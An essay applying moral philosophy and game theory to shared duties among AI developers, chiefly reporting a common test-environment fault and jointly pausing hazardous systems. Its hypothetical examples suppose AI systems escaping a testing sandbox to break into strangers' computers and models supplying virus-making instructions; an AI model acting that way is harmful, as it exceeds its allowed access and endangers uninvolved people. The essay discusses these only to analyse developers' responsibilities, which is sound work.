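# Shared duties with no named bearer: when each AI developer assumes another will act

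## A duty that falls on someone but on no one in particular

The members of a group can all agree that something needs doing, and each be able to do it, yet leave it undone because it was no one's job in particular. AI developers can face this problem when several of them learn of the same danger, such as a flaw in a tool they all use. Philosophers treat it as a question about duties that a group holds together. Economists and psychologists have studied when people who could help actually do, most famously in experiments on bystanders to an emergency.

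In a hypothetical case, four developers, A, B, C and D, send their AI systems to the same outside company for testing before release. The test environment should have no connection to the open internet, but a fault on the testing company's side gives it one, and a system under test can use it to get into the computers of people uninvolved in the test. All four developers learn of the fault. One report to the public authority in charge would get it fixed, and a second report would add nothing. A developer that reports loses 20 units through legal fees, staff time and a week of embarrassing press coverage. If nobody reports, each developer loses 100 units, and the world as a whole, developers included, loses 1,000. The figures are made up, but the set-up resembles the breaches of 2026, in which one testing company's fault affected four developers.

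Of the 1,000 units, the developers lose 400 between them and outsiders lose 600. A single report therefore saves the world 1,000 units at a price of 20, and nobody in the example disputes that somebody should make it. From where A stands, though, A's own losses look like this:

| | Another developer reports | No other developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 20 | 20 |
| A stays silent | 0 | 100 |

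The same table applies to B, C and D. If another developer is going to report, A saves 20 units by keeping quiet. If no other developer is, A saves 80 by reporting. So greed alone is a poor explanation of silence here, because even a developer that cared only about itself would rather lose 20 units than 100. Concern for the outsiders gives A a much stronger motive to want a report, but it doesn't fully settle whether A will make one, because a report from B would protect them just as well.

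### Reasons, duties and bearers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's description of a reason to do something as "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing it. Reasons can conflict. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone at the table is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell the joke; if neither outweighs the other, you may tell it but don't have to. For A, the danger to outsiders counts in favour of reporting, and on these figures it easily outweighs the 20 units that count against.

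The reasons that favour an action can also differ from someone's motives for doing it. A might report the fault mainly because a rival depends on the testing company more than A does. That would be an unattractive motive, but the authority would still fix the fault, and the danger to outsiders would still justify the report.

The danger to outsiders gives A, B, C and D the same very strong reason to report the fault. *Reasons for Action*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons, gives the example of phoning a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is simply that the call would make someone happy, anyone able to bring that about has the same reason. If the reason is that she is *your* friend, it is tied to you. The danger is a reason of the first kind, so it applies to whoever can report, and all four can. If A had promised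 the authority to pass on any fault it came across, it would have a further reason that the others lacked, but nobody in the example has made such a promise.

A duty is something that morality or law requires of an agent, and that others can hold the agent to. In *Essentially Shared Obligations*, Björnsson (2014) is concerned with the kind of obligation that an agent is to blame for not meeting. A good reason to do something does not always amount to a duty. A developer may have a good reason to buy faster computers, but no outsider has any complaint if it saves the money instead. If it has agreed to pay a testing company by the end of the month, though, that company can demand the payment.

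The bearer of a duty is the particular agent on whom it falls, and who fails if it is not fulfilled. In *Williams on ought*, the philosopher Broome describes the "owner" of an ought as responsible for the thing and at fault if it doesn't come about, though he adds that none of these expressions is exactly right. The bearer need not be the person a sentence seems to be about. If Kevin ought to receive a medal from the king, the duty may well be the king's, in which case Kevin does nothing wrong by going home without one.

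The bearer of a duty also doesn't have to be the one who acts. Broome takes a case from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad in which the manager of a firm is under an obligation that the board gets a financial statement every month. A helpful assistant sends it each time without the manager's consent, and so fulfills the manager's obligation. (Broome allows that someone might show the story to be impossible, but he doesn't think anyone has yet.) Even though the manager does nothing, the board knows whom to ask if the statement fails to arrive. With A, B, C and D, the authority has no one in particular to ask. It could ask any of them why it heard nothing, and each could reply that the authority had just as much reason to ask the other three.

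### Duties and knowledge in a group

A shared duty falls on several agents together, with no rule for which of them must act. In Björnsson's main example, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live at some distance from each other around a lake. Each has been using a solvent to paint her boat, and they have just learned that it is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop using it. Many people would say that the three have an obligation to save the fish, since they can, and if the fish die it will be because at least two of them cared too little. But Alice cannot save the fish if the other two keep polluting, so it is hard to say that saving the fish is *her* obligation.

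Several people can have duties to bring about the same thing without sharing a duty. In another of Björnsson's cases, Joe has promised Eve that someone will meet her at the station, and Jill has separately promised Adam that someone will meet Eve there. Joe and Jill each have their own duty, so Joe can fail in his while Jill fulfils hers. If nobody turns up, Eve can complain to Joe and Adam can complain to Jill. The outsiders in the four-developer example have no particular developer to complain to in this way.

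Björnsson argues that people can share a duty without being a team. Suppose that Alice, Bertha and Claudia each believe the fish are doomed, but each gives up the solvent anyway because she wants no further part in killing them. None of them intends to act together with the others, but their combined choices save the fish, and they avoid blame. If he is right, rival AI companies A, B, C and D can share a duty to get the fault fixed without having a common plan or even regularly talking to one another.

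Some philosophers think we should not leave a duty without a particular bearer. David Miller, writing about nations, holds that when suffering continues but could be relieved, we are morally bound to hold some person or collective agent responsible for relieving it. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, argues that Miller's procedure for finding the right nation is flawed. I think Miller's demand is also a little awkward, because it falls on "we", which names no one in particular.

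What the members of a group know about each other also matters. A group has shared knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, even if they don't know that the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think she alone has heard. A group has common knowledge when everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students gain common knowledge once one of them announces the news to the whole class. Our four developers have at least shared knowledge of the fault. Whether they have common knowledge depends on how they found out. A meeting of all four would give it to them, but four private letters would leave each guessing whether the others knew.

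### Races, ignorance and the unilateralist's curse

In this failure, all four developers know of the fault and agree that someone should report it, but nobody does. The world then loses 1,000 units, a loss that any one of them could have prevented by giving up 20. This failure is easy to confuse with other ways a group of developers can go wrong.

In a race, each developer gains by acting badly whatever the rest do, whereas A gains by staying silent only if someone else reports. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race to the bottom on safety would go. One company cuts its safety work to develop faster, its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up, and they all finish in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. For example, suppose that when a developer skips a safety test, it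 gains 20 units and each of the four developers, itself included, loses 10. Skipping then leaves the developer 10 units better off whatever the others do, but if all four skip, each ends up 20 units worse off than if none had.

The distinction between this problem and the race to cut corners is less sharp than it looks, because Askell and colleagues deliberately use a looser definition of a collective action problem. Under their definition, each agent need only expect to do better by not cooperating, given what it expects of the others. A developer that confidently expects B to report fits that description. But in the race, each developer correctly expects the others to cut corners. If A, B, C and D all keep quiet because each expects another to report, all four are wrong, and any of them would report if it found out.

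If no developer knows of the hazard, they fail to act because they have nothing to report, not because each is waiting for another. This is a serious possibility with AI. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures hard to predict, so an overconfident company may release a harmful system without realising it. It is also unclear what anyone ought to have done in such a case. Judith Thomson imagines that, by a freak coincidence, flipping your light switch will badly burn your neighbour. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that you ought to leave the switch alone when you could not possibly have known this. A, B, C and D cannot claim that kind of ignorance.

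The unilateralist's curse occurs when one of many well-meaning agents does something that should not have been done. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

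In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the chance that one agent wrongly goes ahead is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For an action with a true value of −1, and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 per cent. With four agents, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about half.

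Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this situation become more reluctant to act alone. That is sensible advice for the scientist on his way to the conference but would be very bad advice for A, because the curse depends on disagreement over whether the action is a good idea, and the four developers don't disagree about the report.

### Reporting and pausing

Two duties matter most for developers in this position. The first is to report incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm and which others need to know about. For example, it is an incident when a system escapes its test environment and gets into a stranger's computer. The second is to pause a hazardous deployment, which means to stop offering or using an AI system while it poses a serious danger.

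A single discovery can create both duties. If the escape from the test environment also showed that all four developers were selling systems prone to break into other people's computers, someone should tell the authority, and the developers should arguably take those systems out of use until they had a remedy. Under either duty, a developer takes on a burden for the sake of other people, and it can delay by waiting for its rivals to act. But the duties differ, starting with how many of the four developers must act before the danger goes away.

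## "Someone ought to act" and "you ought to act"

Suppose A, B, C and D hold a call about the faulty test environment and agree that "one of the developers ought to report this". A week later, the authority has received no report and the fault is still there. Whether any of the four companies has failed in a duty depends on what they meant, and they could have meant at least five different things.

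The moral philosopher Bernard Williams found two meanings in "One of us ought to go and inform the manager". In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) finds three meanings in the similar sentence "Someone ought to tell the boss", and counts four under Ralph Wedgwood's rival theory.

Notation helps to distinguish the meanings. O(*p*) means that it ought to be that *p*, without specifying whose duty it is. O(*x*, *p*) means that the duty falls on *x*. Broome expresses this in deliberately ungrammatical English as "*x* ought that *p*", because an ordinary "ought" takes only one subject, and the agent that bears a duty may not be the one that acts.

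| What the developers might have meant | In symbols | Who has failed if nobody reports | Who has failed if only A reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ought to be that some developer reports | O(some developer reports) | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| There is a particular developer, say B, that ought to report | For some *x*: O(*x*, *x* reports) | B | B |
| Each developer ought to report | For every *x*: O(*x*, *x* reports) | A, B, C and D, each separately | B, C and D |
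| The developers together ought to see that a report is made | O(the four together, some developer reports) | The four as a group | Nobody |
| Each developer ought to see that a report is made, by whomever | For every *x*: O(*x*, some developer reports) | A, B, C and D, each separately | Nobody |

If all four report, nobody has failed, whichever of these they meant. But three of the reports are redundant and waste 60 units, so it is hard to believe that anyone on the call wanted each developer to send one. If the job was B's and only A reports, B has still failed, at least on a strict view. The authority may not mind, but A can fairly ask why it had to spend units on B's job.

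Wedgwood's theory allows for the meaning on which the developers have the duty as a group. He thinks that when people deliberate together and conclude that one of them ought to do something, the "ought" can apply to the group. Schroeder doubts this, since the conclusion sounds to him like a claim about how things should be. He also complains that if context can supply the group as the agent, it could supply almost anyone. (Philosophers dispute, too, whether people who are not organised can hold a duty as a group at all.)

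It can be clear that one of the four developers ought to report without its being clear, or even true, that B ought to. Similarly, in a raffle with four tickets and one prize, it is certain that one of the tickets will win, but no particular ticket is certain to win. The most tempting mistake is to infer "there is some developer that ought to report" from "it ought to be that some developer reports".

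Broome makes a similar point about another of Williams's examples. "Someone ought to help that old lady" can support the conclusion that Jones ought to help her, but only with an extra premise. One candidate is that if someone ought to do something and only one person can do it, that person ought to do it. This premise would apply to Jones if he were alone on the street with her, but it doesn't apply to four developers who can all write to the authority. By contrast, if Jones is the only person shouting, "Someone ought to stop shouting" directly implies that Jones ought to stop, because the sentence was about a particular person from the start.

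So all four developers on the call could sincerely agree that some developer ought to report, and each could leave believing that it had no duty of its own. Each would be right if they had agreed only on that and nothing else bound them.

### Owned and unowned oughts

An ought is owned if it binds a particular agent, and unowned if it is only about how things should be. Broome compares "Alison ought to get a sun hat" with "Alex ought to get a severe punishment". The sentences have the same grammar, but Alison would normally be at fault for going without a hat, while Alex is not at fault if he escapes his punishment. So the first ought is Alison's, but the second isn't Alex's and may belong to a judge or to no one.

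In another of Schroeder's examples, Luckless Larry has lost his parents, siblings, wife, job and health insurance, and now he has kidney disease. If there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if he asks you what he ought to do, you won't tell him to win the lottery. Schroeder thinks Larry is asking about a different kind of ought, one that you can give as advice and that settles what to do. The person it applies to must be able to act on it, and is accountable for failing to. It is also closely related to obligation. Similarly, if D's chief executive asks her lawyer what D ought to do about the fault, the answer "it ought to be that some developer reports" would hardly help her decide what to do.

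Williams once held that no oughts have owners, but gave up the view in a lecture in 2002. Broome thinks he was right to give it up, and illustrates why with two children's promises. Adam has promised his mother to do more homework than Eve over the next year, and Eve has promised her mother to do at least as much as Adam. If every ought is unowned, then it ought to be that Adam does more homework than Eve, and it also ought to be that he doesn't. Broome thinks it much more sensible to say that Adam has one duty and Eve has another. They can't both succeed, but each can keep their promise if the other does little enough homework.

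Humberstone (1991), in *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, distinguishes two ways an ought can depend on an agent. It can depend on the agent's circumstances. If a court had forbidden C to discuss the test, C would lack an option that A has, so what C ought to do might differ from what A ought to do. It can also depend on who bears the onus, the burden of acting. If the four had agreed during the call that B would write to the authority, the onus would be on B, even though A, C and D could write just as easily.

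People can discuss what ought to be done, and discuss it well, without ever saying who ought to do it. Humberstone thinks an honest discussion of this kind takes the point of view of everyone it could influence, "never mind who it may be 'up to' to do it". Its conclusions contain an unspoken "we". The participants should treat the conduct of anyone they can't influence as fixed. If D hangs up early and won't take calls, the other three should plan around whatever D is going to do. This is sound advice for working out what "we" ought to do, but A, B and C could all follow it and still go home without any of them having volunteered.

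### Duties that another agent can fulfil

If each developer ought to see that a report is made, no matter who makes it, then one report is enough for all four. People have duties like this at work. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas 2024) gives an example in which you are a company's principal accountant, responsible for the filing of its tax return by 5 p.m. today, and your assistant also has the authority to file it. Your duty is to see that the return gets to the tax office by 5, so you have not failed if your assistant sends it while you are out of the room.

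Schroeder objects to duties of this form. If you can have a duty that anything at all be the case, it should make sense to ask whether you ought that your neighbour exercises daily. Schroeder thinks this question is confused, and that what an agent ought to do must be something the agent can do. On his view, the accountant's duty would presumably be to *make sure* that someone files the return.

This small change of wording can affect whether a developer has met its duty. Suppose that B reports the fault without telling anyone else, and A neither reports it nor checks whether anyone has. A has met its duty by luck if the duty was that a report reach the authority, but has failed if it was to make sure that one did.

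Krogh and Herrestad's case of the manager and the helpful assistant, which Broome borrows, favours the more lenient view. Vranas gives a similar case, in which a man promises his mother that his son will call her today, and seconds later the boy calls without knowing of the promise. The man has kept his promise without doing anything. Both cases are persuasive, but in neither would bad luck have harmed anyone. The argument for a duty to make sure is stronger when a fault exposes strangers' computers, because without that duty A can leave the strangers' safety to chance and need not find out what happened.

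### Obligatory, but not for anyone

In Vranas's example, the company's network crashes at 4:55, as the assistant is about to file the tax return. You can no longer get the return in on time, and if nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, it is no longer your duty that the return arrives by 5. But the tax regulation is still in force, so one might think it is still obligatory that the return arrives by then. Vranas doesn't insist that it is, but he argues that the two claims wouldn't contradict each other. He thinks something can be obligatory without being obligatory for anyone.

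Vranas's main example is a town that bans dogs from its courthouse at all times because its only judge is severely allergic to them. The regulation instructs the mayor to put one person in sole charge of enforcing the ban. That person dies, and the mayor has not yet appointed a successor. The ban still stands, but according to Vranas, it is now nobody's duty that the courthouse be free of dogs.

A duty on everyone not to bring dogs in doesn't capture the whole ban, because a stray could wander in without anyone breaching that duty, and the judge is allergic to strays too. Vranas argues that adding a duty on everyone to remove strays doesn't solve this, because nobody currently has the job of enforcing the ban, so nobody has a duty to remove them.

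The fault in the test environment is rather like the stray. None of the four developers put it there, all of them can see it, and nobody has assigned any of them to remove it.

A sceptic can still resist Vranas's conclusion. The mayor presumably has a duty to appoint someone, and visitors have a duty to leave their dogs at home. Perhaps those are the only obligations, and their purpose is to keep dogs out of the courthouse.

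A more sweeping objection is that it makes no sense to require something without requiring it of someone. Vranas answers with the example of a fire code. The lawmakers agree that "Every building shall have an emergency exit", but can't agree whether to make owners or builders responsible, so they leave that to future lawmakers. A building without an exit then violates the code, although the code makes no one responsible for providing one. Vranas admits that what is possible for a fire code may not be possible for morality. The example shows only that such requirements sometimes make sense.

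In another of his cases, you have promised to vote, and a stranger in another country has promised to vote there. Morality requires you both to keep your promises, so it is obligatory that you both vote. But it isn't your duty or the stranger's that you *both* vote. Nor is it a duty the two of you have as a group, since neither of you knows that the other exists and you never promised anything together. This is probably the easiest of his examples to accept, and the least worrying, because if you and the stranger each do your own part, there is nothing left to do. In the courthouse case, the judge may still have to share the building with a dog even if everyone does their own part.

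Some philosophers reject the idea of an obligation that belongs to no one. In *Ought and agency*, Skibra (2022) quotes Peter Geach's view that an obligation essentially relates to an agent and "is somebody's obligation". Others accept sentences about what ought to be, but deny that they have much to do with obligation. James Forrester thought that "There should be no more war" means little more than that a world without war would be better. If he is right, the developers on the call may only have agreed that a report would be good.

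Vranas accepts that many such sentences are only about what would be good. He denies that this is true of his voting case, because the requirement comes from the two promises and would hold even if both of you voting would make the world worse. He argues that some things are obligatory without being obligatory for anyone, but says his arguments don't establish that there are obligations without owners. Someone like Geach may feel that this fine distinction concedes most of his point.

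The two sides agree that an unowned ought does not, by itself, put A under a duty. Vranas thinks it can still give A a reason to act. For example, anyone who knows that the courthouse should be free of dogs has a reason to remove a stray if they can, even though they have no obligation to. He says people may sometimes even have an obligation to help bring about what is obligatory for nobody. But there are exceptions, such as when your father knows you will vote for a racist and so has no need to persuade you to keep your promise to vote. Vranas leaves it to others to work out when these inferences hold.

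### Does "ought" have one meaning or two?

Part of the trouble on the call is that English uses "ought" both for what should happen and for what someone has to do. Schroeder thinks the word is simply ambiguous, and his evidence is how English speakers understand certain pairs of sentences. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, who is accountable if he doesn't. "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" describes the same kiss but doesn't work as advice to him. "Seemed" doesn't produce this difference, since "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" mean the same thing. Schroeder therefore argues that "ought", in at least one of its senses, connects an agent to an action.

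Finlay and Snedegar reply in *One Ought Too Many* that "ought" has one meaning. On their theory, a claim that something ought to be the case always compares it with a set of alternatives, which depends on the context. If the developers are discussing which of them should report, the alternatives to B reporting are that A, C or D does, and "B ought to report" means that B would be the best choice. If B's own managers are deciding what to do, the alternatives include staying silent and complaining privately to the testing company. B could choose any of these, so in this context the sentence can guide B.

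Finlay and Snedegar explain Schroeder's pair of sentences by style. "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" is longer than it needs to be, so listeners look for a reason for the wording and take the question to be who should do the kissing. They also think the right setting can overcome this. When the host of a dating show is about to reveal which contestant owes Lucy a kiss, and announces, "Lucy ought to be kissed by… Bill," it does sound as though Bill has an obligation.

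Their theory neatly accounts for what went wrong on the call. The developers compared two outcomes, one in which some developer reports and one in which none does. No single company chooses between those outcomes, because A cannot ensure on its own that nobody reports. So no company learned from the comparison which of its own options to take.

Almotahari and Rabern, in *The Onus in 'Ought'*, doubt that a single "ought" applied to whole situations can ever show who bears the onus. They start from an old principle of Greek ethics, that one ought to suffer a wrong rather than do one. Suppose that either Ann will wrong Betty or Betty will wrong Ann. Applied to Ann, the principle means that Betty should wrong Ann rather than the other way round. Applied to Betty, it means the opposite. On the standard theory, it ought to be that *p* if *p* is true in all the best of the relevant situations. The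 best situations would then have to be ones where only Betty does wrong and also ones where only Ann does, which is impossible however the situations are ranked. The theory therefore makes the principle contradict itself, when in fact the principle is consistent, even if it is false.

A version for developers would be that each ought to pay for a report itself rather than leave another to pay. From A's standpoint, it is better that A reports than that B does, and the reverse holds for B. The authority gets one report at a cost of 20 units in either case, so a ranking of outcomes alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and it cannot rank each above the other.

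Almotahari and Rabern consider some repairs. Finlay and Snedegar's alternatives don't seem to help, because the principle already contains its own "rather than". Adding "sees to it that" doesn't help much either. Depending on where the phrase goes, the contradiction comes back, the principle becomes advice to get someone to wrong you, or it no longer fits people who do wrong unintentionally. Almotahari and Rabern leave open whether a repair is possible, but say it isn't obvious what it would be.

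They see two possible solutions, and both have problems. One is to accept that "ought" is ambiguous, but this looks like a poor explanation if other languages, and words like "may" and "can", show the same pattern. The other is to treat personal obligation as the basic meaning of "ought", but then it is unclear how to account for sentences that assign the obligation to nobody, such as the one the developers agreed on.

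Lee, in *On the Agent-Relativity of 'Ought'*, proposes a fix that keeps a single meaning for "ought". It ranks situations by a particular agent's obligations instead of by how good they are for the world. The situations where Betty does the wrong rank highest by Ann's obligations, and those where Ann does it rank highest by Betty's. These are two separate rankings, so they don't contradict each other. But Lee accepts that the meaning of such a sentence must include the agent somewhere. For the developers, it matters little whether the company is specified in the word "ought" or in the standard behind it, as long as somebody names the company.

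### A reason for everyone to want a report

It is easy to confuse the difference between owned and unowned oughts with the difference between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, has a test for telling the two kinds of reason apart: write out the general principle behind a reason and look for a mention of the person who has it. In the case of the phone call, "it will make someone happy" is neutral, and "it will make *your friend* happy" is relative. (The details are contested. Hammerton, in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, writes that an adequate formal account has proven difficult, and defends a new one.)

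Nagel's test is about what a reason mentions, whereas ownership is about who has failed if the thing doesn't happen. An ought can therefore have an owner even when the reason for it is neutral. Utilitarians, for example, think that everyone ought to do whatever achieves the most good, so each person is bound to pursue a neutral aim. An ought can also lack an owner even though the reasons involved are relative. In Vranas's voting case, each promise gives a relative reason to the person who made it, but nobody owns the ought that both people vote.

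The danger to outsiders is a neutral reason, so until someone writes to the authority, all four developers have a reason to report. But they all have reason to want only a single report. Once B has sent one, A has as much reason as B to be glad of it and no reason to send a copy. Even before that, A could serve the same end by persuading B to write. The people whose computers are exposed also have reason to want a report, including those who have never heard of the authority and couldn't make one.

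Showing that A in particular must report requires a further fact about A. For example, A may have promised to report, be the only developer able to, or have good reason to think the other three won't.

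## Reporting needs one developer, pausing usually needs several

Suppose A, B, C and D spend 1, 2, 3 and 4 units on protecting themselves from a common danger. If they pool the money in a repair fund, they get 10 units' worth of protection. If each pays for the lock on one door of a shared building, a burglar will choose A's door, and everyone gets 1 unit's worth. If each searches for the same antidote and only the best-funded search finds it, everyone gets 4 units' worth and the other three searches are wasted.

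The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used differences like these to classify public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists had traditionally assumed that the benefit depended on the sum of contributions. Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

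Some goods have a threshold instead. The fish in Björnsson's lake need two of the three neighbours to give up the solvent, and gain nothing more if the third does too. When each member can only act or not act, a threshold of one creates a one-suffices duty, which is a shared duty fully met once any member acts. If every member must act to reach the threshold, the group has an all-needed duty.

### Two excuses for doing nothing

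Suppose only A and B know about the faulty test environment, and the costs are the same as before. Each cell lists A's loss first, then B's.

| One report is enough | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 20, 20 | 20, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, 20 | 100, 100 |

Now suppose A and B have each released a system that will give anyone working instructions for making a dangerous virus. If A withdraws its system, a terrorist can still use B's. A developer loses 20 units by pausing, and each developer loses 100 units unless both pause.

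| Both must pause | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 20, 20 | 120, 100 |
| A carries on | 100, 120 | 100, 100 |

A does best to report if B won't report, and to pause if B will pause too. Let *p* be the chance A gives to B acting. A loses 100(1 − *p*) units on average if it stays silent and 20 if it reports, so it should report if *p* is below 80 per cent. A loses 20 + 100(1 − *p*) units on average if it pauses and 100 if it carries on, so it should pause if *p* is above 20 per cent.

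Trust between the developers therefore helps with pausing but hinders reporting. Askell and colleagues list high trust first among five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate, but they add in their notes that it has the opposite effect in an "anti-coordination" game. The first table shows such a game, because each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other.

A developer that keeps quiet about the fault can excuse its silence by saying that another developer will act. This is diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, in which each agent is less likely to act because others could. Refusing to pause is different, because the developer's excuse is that the others won't pause. If A refuses, it isn't leaving the job to B, since the instructions would still be available from A even if B did everything in its power.

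The remedies also differ. A, B, C and D can solve the reporting problem by appointing B to report the fault, as long as B does it. Appointing B to pause would achieve nothing, because the other three systems would still be on sale.

A pause that works only if every developer joins gets harder to start as the group grows. With four developers and the same costs, A should pause only if it is more than 20 per cent sure that B, C and D will *all* pause. If the three decide independently, each must be at least 58 per cent likely to pause. With ten developers, each of the other nine must be about 84 per cent likely to pause.

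When the threshold lies in between, a developer can use either excuse. Suppose two of the four developers must act, and A thinks each of the others has an independent 1 in 2 chance of acting. There is a 1 in 8 chance that none of them acts, which would make A's effort futile, and a 1 in 2 chance that at least two do, which would make it unnecessary. That leaves a 3 in 8 chance that A's effort makes the difference, compared with 1 in 8 if one developer were enough or if all four had to act.

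### Why theory favours the pause

Hirshleifer's main result seems to suggest that pausing is the easier duty. Groups tend to provide too little of a public good, and he showed that the shortfall is smallest under the weakest-link rule, larger when contributions add up, and largest under the best-shot rule. The usual cause is free riding, or enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. Nobody can free-ride on the locks of the shared building, because a developer that buys a cheaper lock immediately makes itself less safe.

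Experiments with people support this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), subjects contributed in turn. Free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts.

Taking turns matters a great deal here. If A goes first and visibly pauses, B can pause and lose 20 units or carry on and lose 100, so B will pause, and A can safely pause first. If A goes first on reporting and visibly stays silent, B again must choose between losing 20 and losing 100, so B will report and A will lose nothing. But when A and B must choose without seeing what the other does, they can fail to pause even though neither wants a free ride. A may be willing to lose 20 units by pausing and still carry on, for fear that B won't pause and A will lose the 100 as well.

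When several developers disagree about how long to pause, the theory implies that the least worried one sets the length. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* works through the case of two people who want different amounts of a weakest-link good. Neither will give more than the other, because the excess would be wasted, so the one who wants less sets the amount for both. If developer A thinks a joint pause is worthwhile for up to three weeks and developer B for up to eight, they will pause for three.

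### Which duties are which

Whether one developer is enough depends on how the harm comes about, so two duties to pause can belong in different rows.

| Duty | Who must act | Typical excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Report a fault common to all four developers | Any one of them | "Another will report it" |
| Report an incident with one's own system | The developer of that system | None of this kind |
| Pause when any single system would cause the harm | All of them | "The others won't pause" |
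| Pause when the harm needs two systems together | Either of the two | "The other will pause" |
| Slow down a race | Every developer helps a little | "My share is small, and I would fall behind" |

Reporting an incident with one's own system is a duty that already has an owner. If D's system breaks into a stranger's computer, D can't reasonably expect A to report it. A may never hear of it, and D is the one with the records. (This is an argument about who is best placed to report. Whether the law agrees is a separate matter.)

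A pause is an all-needed duty only if each system would be almost certain to cause the harm. If each of the four systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the overall chance is about 34 per cent. A can lower it to about 27 per cent by pausing alone, which is a worthwhile reduction. If each system has a 90 per cent chance, A's pause reduces the overall chance only from 99.99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. So "the others won't pause" is a much better excuse when the systems are extremely dangerous than when they are moderately dangerous.

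Suppose a criminal needs two systems to cause harm. A's system is good at finding flaws in other people's software but refuses to write attacks, while C's writes attacks but can't find the flaws. A pause by either developer stops him, so each can wait for the other to act, as with a report. If B's system can also find flaws and D's can also write attacks, A's pause works only if B pauses too. A and B then share an all-needed duty, although C and D could make it unnecessary by both pausing.

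Slowing a race depends roughly on developers' total restraint, but delaying the first system of a dangerous kind also depends on how that restraint is distributed among them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers within some territory produce AIs above a specified level of capability. Suppose developer A would reach that level in 12 months, B in 14, C in 15 and D in 20. If A alone takes an extra six weeks, the first such system arrives six weeks later. If A alone takes an extra six months, it arrives only two months later, because B reaches that level in month 14.

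Hirshleifer's correction contains a formula for such intermediate cases. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and give each a weight:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If *w*₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and 0, the contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from the start of this section add up to 2.75 units. The weights for slowing a race probably decline like this, since every developer's restraint helps but the least restrained developer's matters most.

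### What developers have said about pausing

Askell and colleagues wrote down the choice facing an AI company in general terms in 2019. A company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let *a* be its payoff if both companies cooperate, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. It is rational for the company to cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

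where *p* is the probability that the other company will cooperate. The five factors follow from this: cooperation becomes more attractive as *p*, *a* or *b* rises, and as *c* or *d* falls.

In the table where both must pause, *a* is −20, *b* is −120, and *c* and *d* are both −100. Suppose a developer also wins customers worth 90 units if it carries on while its rival pauses. This changes *c* to −10, so A does better to carry on even if B is certain to pause. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the race to skip safety tests.

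If A only fears pausing in vain, good evidence that B will pause is enough for A to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence gives A no reason to pause, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining developers that carry on. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the first problem easier to solve, though they note that even a prisoner's dilemma becomes easier when companies face it repeatedly and can retaliate.

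In July 2026, employees of the leading developers signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

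These statements plainly express the second excuse. Nobody quoted suggests that a rival will slow down so that the others don't have to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the harsher of the two readings in its title, but the employees' words fit either reading.

The signers were not fully united. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. He thought the statement was mainly valuable for spreading awareness that they needed to coordinate. The statement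 did not call for a pause, and OpenAI's message of support, as thezvi quoted it, placed the need for one "at some point in the future".

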